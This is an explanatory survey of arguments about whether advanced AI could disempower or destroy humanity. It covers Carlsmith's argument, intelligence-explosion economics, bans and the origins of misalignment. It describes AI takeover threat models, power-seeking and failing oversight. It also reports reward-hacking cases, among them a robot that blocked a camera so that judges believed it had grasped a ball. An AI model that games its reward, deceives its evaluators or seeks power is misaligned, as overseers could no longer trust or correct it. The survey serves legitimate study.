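# Whether Advanced AI Could Overcome Humanity: the Arguments, the Limits and the Influence of Stories

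## What the argument claims and where it came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill every human being or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. The novelist Samuel Butler described a version of this idea in a newspaper letter in 1863, and the mathematician Alan Turing repeated it on British radio in 1951, but few academics worked on it before the 2010s. It now has a research literature, and the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly endorsed the concern. Many critics dispute it. Some doubt that machines will become capable enough to threaten humanity. Others accept that they might, but doubt that such machines would turn against people, or would win if they did.

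### The main terms

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. Disempowerment means people have lost control over the main decisions about the future, whether or not they survive. An AI takeover is an event or process by which AI systems gain that control against human wishes.

Writers often treat extinction and disempowerment as one claim, but the two need different evidence. To show that a deadly virus designed and released by an AI system would cause extinction, someone would have to show that it could reach and kill everybody, including people on remote islands and in sealed shelters. Who governed the world at the time would hardly matter. The usual example of disempowerment is the chimpanzee. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that no single person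 or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power over it compared with humans. Chimpanzees still exist, and evidence that humans could end up in a similar position would concern who runs the companies, armies and power grids, and whether people could take the decisions back. The fact that people are numerous and widely scattered is therefore a fair reason to doubt extinction, but almost no reason to expect that people will stay in charge.

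"Loss of control" is a less precise phrase. Often it means only that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer stop or correct it, which could happen briefly and to a single system. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use it to mean that AI systems hold political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They don't count that outcome as an existential risk, though they do count extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population over thousands of years) and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. On the definition given above, however, a permanent AI government that people never agreed to would be an existential catastrophe. Two writers can therefore predict the same future and disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

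An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Carlsmith also requires that it plan using a model of the world. MuZero, a program that learns a model of chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, meets his definition, but a thermostat does not. An agent in this sense doesn't need a robot body, and a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers meant it to pursue. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has malfunctioned, but it is not misaligned, because it was still pursuing what its makers intended. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

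In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, but the argument does not require one. Carlsmith's version requires only that AI systems outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of machines of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy, could be dangerous because of their number.

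### Two premises, or six steps

In its shortest form, the argument has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity or, in the broader version, disempower it. The conclusion follows from these premises, so all the disagreement is about whether they are true.

Carlsmith breaks the same reasoning into six steps and gives it a deadline, 2070.

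1. It will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In plain terms, someone could afford to build a machine that outdoes the best people at work such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that makes plans, and that understands what power over people would do for those plans.
2. "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy" such systems. Companies and governments will want them because they are useful, or will get them as a by-product of the cheapest way to build something else.
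3. It will be "much harder" to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway. Dangerous versions will be easier to make than safe ones, and buyers may not see the difference.
4. Some deployed systems will "seek power in unintended and high-impact ways". The fault shows itself in the real world, and at great cost: Carlsmith suggests a total of more than $1 trillion in damage.
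5. Some of this power-seeking will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering" more or less all of humanity. People try to stop the systems and fail for good.
6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe." The future that follows is drastically worse than the futures people could otherwise have had.

Carlsmith gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true, then multiplies the probabilities together. His total was about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. The argument doesn't require an AI to improve itself at explosive speed or a single machine to rule the world, though people associate both ideas with it. Many competing systems could together push people aside. Carlsmith also warns that a catastrophe could still happen if one of his steps is false, because it could come about in ways his list leaves out.

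The sixth and last step is true by definition if "existential catastrophe" includes any permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Carlsmith instead follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which makes the step a judgement about value. Someone who expected AI rulers to create a splendid future could accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. One reason for such optimism is the belief that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to see what is right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason, because a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over machines. He writes that sharing power with AI might turn out to be the right course, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.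 *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also lists permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

### Four ways to survive

If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, two for each premise. The table compares them with Carlsmith's steps.

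| Route to survival | What happens | Where Carlsmith's chain breaks | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier | The science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough | Step 1 | More computing power has brought steady gains, and AI may help to improve AI |
| Ban | Humanity forbids research into AI of this power | Step 2, or step 4 because nobody deploys the systems | Developers are in a race, and each gains by going on |
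| Harmless goals | Powerful systems exist, but destroying people would not serve their goals | Steps 3 and 4 | AI systems and people would compete for resources and for control |
| Reliable oversight | People detect and disable the dangerous systems | Step 5 | Safety tools are fallible, and this one has to work for thousands of years |

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's routes to survival with slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another. Every slice has holes, but humanity survives if any one slice stops the danger. This is less reassuring if the holes line up, so that the same cause makes several routes fail. For example, a race between companies could both wreck a ban and shorten the time for safety testing.

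The table shows roughly where a limiting factor would act. A limiting factor is anything that would prevent, slow or weaken an adversarial AI, which is one that works against human interests, whether or not from malice. Some limits fit the table badly. For example, a clever and hostile system might depend on power stations and chip factories that only people can run. Even if no ban or monitor stopped it, it could not win without the people it would have to defeat. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. By that definition this system is not extremely powerful, so the first premise fails. Carlsmith treats the same obstacle under step five, where he lists money, secrecy, computing power and human labour among the things that could decide whether an AI succeeds. Bargaining is also hard to place. An AI that leaves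 people alone because it gains more from trade than from war belongs under harmless goals, though its goals may be no less harmful than before and the peace lasts only as long as the terms suit it.

The arguments also differ in timescale. Cappelen and colleagues think in terms of a few thousand years, so a chip shortage lasting until 2080 would hardly affect their argument. It would defeat Carlsmith's argument as he dates it, though he says that his main reasoning does not depend on the date.

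Cappelen and colleagues also use the four routes to press sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, since the usual response is just to call stories of destruction speculative. That demand is reasonable, but it does not prove the second premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any goal, and that its leading defenders have not established a strong enough version. Someone who agrees with Thorstad can doubt that a conflict would ever start, and can do so without relying on a ban or perfect monitoring.

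### How the argument developed

Butler was a young English settler in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it, with some mischief, to engines and watches. He wrote that people were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly rather than kill them, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler thus described disempowerment without extinction. He also noted that machines could not reproduce by themselves, but he thought people might remove this limit because it was in their interest. He ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if such a war is already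 impossible, human servitude has begun.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, credits Turing with the idea that machines might take over soon after becoming intelligent. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing supposed that machines could learn, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Once that began, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain why the machines would want control.

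Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described an early form of the problem now called misalignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines can do more than their makers put into them, contrary to the popular view, and noted that checkers programs could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a machine might work too fast for anyone to correct while pursuing an instruction that was only "a colorful imitation" of what its owner wanted. Such a machine could do harm without hating anyone. A bottle factory set to maximise output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

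I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, proposed a mechanism for runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often quote his line that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but omit his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that such an explosion might end in utopia or in the "extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving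 people. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he later changed his mind. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspects that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

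Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) first combined these ideas into one argument. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. He also developed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's idea that agents with very different goals have reason to acquire the same things, including power. Together, these claims explain why a machine might seek power, which Turing had not explained. Bostrom focused particularly on a single system coming to dominate the world, an assumption that Carlsmith later dropped.

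On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable concern. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement contains no argument, and it does not specify whether the danger comes from misaligned systems or from people who misuse obedient ones. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports from the preamble that the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. It provided evidence that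 prominent people in the field took extinction seriously. The headline of the press release put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", a comparison of size that the signed sentence does not make.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dropped most of the hedging. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerned disempowerment. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defends the same position. MIRI's researchers hold that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that building them would be lethal. They call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their present understanding and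 methods. They look to governments to prevent this, and of the four routes to survival they rely on the ban.

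## How AI could become powerful enough, and what could slow or stop it

The best-known reason to expect AI to pass human level and keep improving is that AI could improve AI, a process Good described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion." Economists have since modeled this process mathematically. In their models, a machine that can do research does not automatically cause an explosion.

### AI that does AI research

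An AI company can make its systems more capable by buying more computing power or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. More computing power requires money, factories and electricity. Better algorithms come from research, which is largely thinking, writing code and running experiments on computers. An AI system that does part of this research helps find better algorithms, which make the next system more capable, and that system then does more of the research. This loop might proceed quickly because it can run on chips the company already owns.

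The simplest model of the loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = cA^p

A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which they improve, c sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly better algorithms speed up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. The table uses c = 1 per year and starts at A = 1.

| p | A after one year | A after two years | Time for each new doubling |
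|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | Gets longer |
| 1 | About 2.7 | About 7.4 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | No finite value | Gets shorter |

With p = 1.5, A reaches 400 after 1.9 years and grows without limit as time approaches two years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. The important question is how large A gets before something outside the equation stops it.

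Two opposing forces determine p. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers p. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from a model's training data only once. But better algorithms also supply more and better AI researchers, which raises p. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses p as the sum of two terms. The first is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The second is the boost that more capable AI gives to research, multiplied by the gain in capability that better algorithms bring. Growth keeps accelerating on its own only if p exceeds 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, where people do the research, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Even an AI that could do all of the research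 might therefore not set off an explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

The value of p can also change. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, the total falls by half, and then progress stalls until something improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

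### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. A one-point rise on the index has taken about 15% more compute, or algorithms about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has roughly doubled with each doubling of effort. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

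The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which Claude's score rose by 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. One estimate that the paper lists but does not use is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that rate in the same formula would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what AI companies would have to measure and publish to settle the question.

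Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this would imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

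Tadepalli estimates capability from the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The main evidence for efficiency is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test. Both estimates must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The capability estimate is 3.45 and the efficiency estimate is 1.07, both with wide margins of error. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share rose from 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

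### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Someone who thinks of a better way to train an AI usually has to test it, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function of constant elasticity. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

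F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, and K stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output to 1.98, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. With σ = 2, the same increase raises output to about 30.

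The ceiling is much higher when σ is only slightly below 1. At σ = 0.9, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about 7.5 times, and no amount of extra labour can raise it more than 512 times. Compute would eventually limit progress, but perhaps only after AI had changed a great deal.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A large shift towards compute would suggest that companies can easily replace one with the other. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Another estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable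 from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because one counts compute as the input and the other counts experiments close to the size of the leading models. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, so compute looks like a good substitute for staff. But as the leading models grew, each experiment close to their size needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that staff were not a good substitute for them.

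The data can't settle which version is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The higher estimate also depends on the method used, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Both later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

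Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that software alone could drive an explosion. In reply to the bottleneck argument, Davidson says good researchers get more from the same chips by choosing experiments carefully and testing ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but in their model, skill at learning from small experiments affects whether an explosion happens only if AI keeps getting better at it. Forethought's researchers also estimate how much software progress each doubling of research effort brings. According to Tadepalli, one of their papers gives a range of 1 to 4 doublings, and another gives a central figure of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Those figures favour an explosion if AI has already automated all the research and compute for experiments does not run short.

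### Diminishing returns and slow adoption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. He thinks so strong a claim needs strong evidence, and argues that what we know about research counts against it. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as it had in the early 1970s. A process also moves only as fast as its slowest essential part, so speeding up the other parts helps less and less. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady, linear gains at tasks such as chess.

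These are good reasons not to assume that p is above 1, but they don't show that it is below 1. The chip industry kept up exponential progress by hiring more researchers, and an AI company might add researchers by running more copies of a program. The estimates above already include diminishing returns and are still close to the threshold.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger for research that depends on physical experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that choose which hypotheses to test. More intelligent agents chose better, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to make every discovery in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. The simulation assumes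 that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Clever experimenters often can, but they cannot quickly observe what a drug does over 20 years. Luuk accepts that this limit offers weak protection in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity. They argue that its effects come from use, which has to wait for products, habits, organisations and laws to change, even if its abilities keep growing. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are well known. People may also have access to AI without using it much. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of them used one on a given day. In slides for a talk,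 Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence brings as much power as many people suppose. People already think with the help of tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI. They see few practical tasks at which AI could beat such people as decisively as it beats humans at chess. They predict that it will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also don't think self-improvement would produce superintelligence, since a program cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. In a footnote, however, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply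 on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### The record of 2026

Progress since September 2025 has undermined Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that month that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives each new model the same task of making a piece of training code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach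 4 times.

Claude has done less well at deciding what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was preferred only about 20% of the time. In a separate project, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23% of a gap in performance. Claude agents later closed 97% of the same gap. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

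The bottlenecks that sceptics point to have also appeared. Anthropic reports that its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, but over the same years the companies also bought far more compute and hired many more people. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in task length. This acceleration doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff, which is what Thorstad doubts.

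AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, May 2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain computational problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. These results make it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know.

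Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, however, because a computer can check a proof, and nobody has to build a laboratory or wait for a patient to recover. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in work that machines can easily check, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the proofs without changing their view, because they never said that AI's abilities would stall.

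Their argument about adoption is weaker for the AI companies themselves, though. The feedback loop depends on a few thousand engineers changing how they work, not on hospitals or air traffic controllers doing so, and engineers at Anthropic made that change in little more than a year. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit what a powerful AI could reach at first, but it would not necessarily stop a company from building one.

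Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked a different question, whether the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was a 20% chance among AI experts and 8% among experienced forecasters.

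### Many workers instead of one genius

Cappelen and colleagues point out that even without an intelligence explosion, AI could become dangerous because many copies could run at once. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a copy of the finished model can run on only a few. If each copy needed ten, a company that had trained a model on 100,000 chips could use them to run 10,000 copies. By contrast, a country would need years to educate 10,000 more engineers.

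Whitfill and Wu calculate how many copies of an AI could run by multiplying the quality of the algorithms by the available compute, then dividing by the compute that one copy needs. Doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of the software would double the number of copies. The copies would not need sleep, and if one learned a skill, the company could give it to all the others. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

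Tadepalli's objection about students and Alec Radford applies here too, since a crowd of mediocre workers may never make the discovery that one exceptional person would. But it matters most for original research. Much of an organisation's power comes from ordinary skilled work, such as planning deliveries, finding flaws in software or answering customers, and more workers usually get more of it done. A stronger limit is that somebody has to give the copies this work and the access that goes with it. The copies would also still depend on human industry for chips and electricity, unless robot factories could supply them.

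### Bans and pauses

Governments could act before then by forbidding companies to train more powerful systems. A ban would work even if the technical bottlenecks turned out to be weak. The main difficulty is the race between developers. Anthropic writes that whoever continued during a pause could take the lead, and that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. It would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

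Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, called for the option of an industry-wide pause, though Fortune (2026) described it as urging a pause. The company kept developing models, as one would expect from its own account of the incentives. Governments face similar pressure, since a country that holds back alone may fall behind a rival. Barnett adds that AI companies can lobby against limits, and that voters and businesses that rely on AI may resist them. But the public can also oppose AI's expansion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

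Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes how governments could enforce a ban. They would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, track new chips as they left the factory, and restrict research that made training cheaper. People could keep using existing models. Each country would need proof that its rivals were obeying the same rules. The plan is conceivable because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

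The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Barnett takes this as a sign that rivals could do so again. Anthropic is less hopeful, noting that such arms control systems took decades to build and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

Governments could lose the ability to impose a ban before they decide they want one. Smuggling and ordinary sales could scatter chips too widely for anyone to track. Developers could learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the legal limit. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30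 in two years.

A dangerous model might also exist before the ban began. The files of a leading openly available model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to watch the small groups of chips that can run a model, as well as the large groups that can train one.

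AI that can do AI research would make the ban harder to enforce. Barnett's plan relies on there being few people who can advance the field, so that governments could keep track of them and interview them about their work. That would achieve little if a program could do the same research on a small number of hidden chips. A strong feedback loop would therefore weaken the ban when it was most needed. Barnett concedes that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, and recommends that governments start tracking chips and building ways to monitor them now, while this is still fairly cheap.

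## Why an AI might end up with goals its makers did not intend

Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and he called this the "orthogonality thesis". Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. A machine that was very good at planning could aim to cure malaria or to cover the Earth with paperclip factories.

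The thesis has a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple program could not pursue justice, because it could not represent what justice is. More importantly, the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. It gives no reason to think that harmful goals are likely, or that an AI system will have final goals at all. Someone could accept it and still expect every AI to be kind because its makers trained it to be. The case for misalignment therefore depends on what training does.

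### Two ways for training to go wrong

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly. They build a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, and choose a formula that scores what it does. An algorithm then changes the values little by little to raise the score. When a system learns by trial and error, researchers call this score a reward. The developers can see the reward and the behaviour but can't easily tell what goal the system is pursuing.

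Reward misspecification happens when the reward formula fails to capture what the developers want. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 philosophy paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes a program that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers needed something a computer could measure, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The underside is at height zero when the red brick lies upright on the table, and one brick high when it sits on the blue brick. But it is also about one brick high when the red brick lies upside down on the table. Flipping the brick is easier than stacking it, so the program learned to flip it.

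The program did exactly what the formula rewarded, much like Wiener's bottle factory. Replacing the formula with human judges may not solve the problem, because people can only reward what they see. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a program whose trainers wanted it to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which made the judges think it had grasped the ball. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

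Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a different goal that happened to fit the training, and the difference appears only when conditions change. In another experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests with keys. The training levels had many chests and few keys, so picking up a key usually led to a reward. The researchers then tested the program on levels with many keys and few chests. A program whose only goal was to open chests would have collected only as many keys as it could use. This one kept collecting keys because it had learned to pursue them for their own sake.

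In a maze game, a program that was meant to find cheese learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been during training. Checking the reward would not have revealed this fault, because the reward was correct. More varied training may help, but it does not reliably fix the problem, which researchers still saw after they had put the cheese in other places for some of the training. Any set of training examples fits more than one rule, and the developers may not learn which rule the system has picked up until it meets a case where the rules lead to different actions.

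These programs were small and their mistakes were harmless. They show that both kinds of failure happen, but not how often or how badly these failures would affect a system that has learned from a large part of human writing.

### How much the wrong goal would matter

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, doubts that a system with a goal must pursue it relentlessly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she describes a range of possible systems, from a thermostat to a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes. A utility maximiser would often have reason to control anything that affected those outcomes. No real system can do all the calculations this requires, so all of them fall short of it, and many useful ones may fall far short. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number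 of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so. Similarly, an AI that worked for Walmart might forecast sales and plan strategy, but never consider inventing a technology to control shoppers' minds.

Customers have a reason to want goal-directed AI, because they can give it an objective and let it decide on the steps. But if AI that strongly maximises an objective tends to cause nasty surprises, customers will also have a reason to avoid it. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

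Some theorists expect AI systems to make themselves more consistent over time, because a system with inconsistent preferences works against itself. Grace responds with an example in which an attempt to become consistent fails. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they remain circular if the system tries to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally. Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency, but nobody has shown how strong it is, or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster.

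By contrast, MIRI's researchers regard solving problems over a long period as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. To complete a year-long project, a system has to notice when a plan has failed and find another, whereas a robot that only follows rules would stop at the first unforeseen obstacle. This is a good reason to expect persistence from the systems that companies most want to build, but a weaker reason to expect a system to keep pursuing anything once its project is over.

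Grace's other main objection is that an AI could have slightly wrong values without causing a catastrophe. People disagree about what matters, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking happened to go. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would rule no worse, on average, than other people would. Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values that trainers intend and the values that the AI learns. Perfect alignment would require *d* to be zero, but survival requires only that it be small enough, and nobody knows how small that is.

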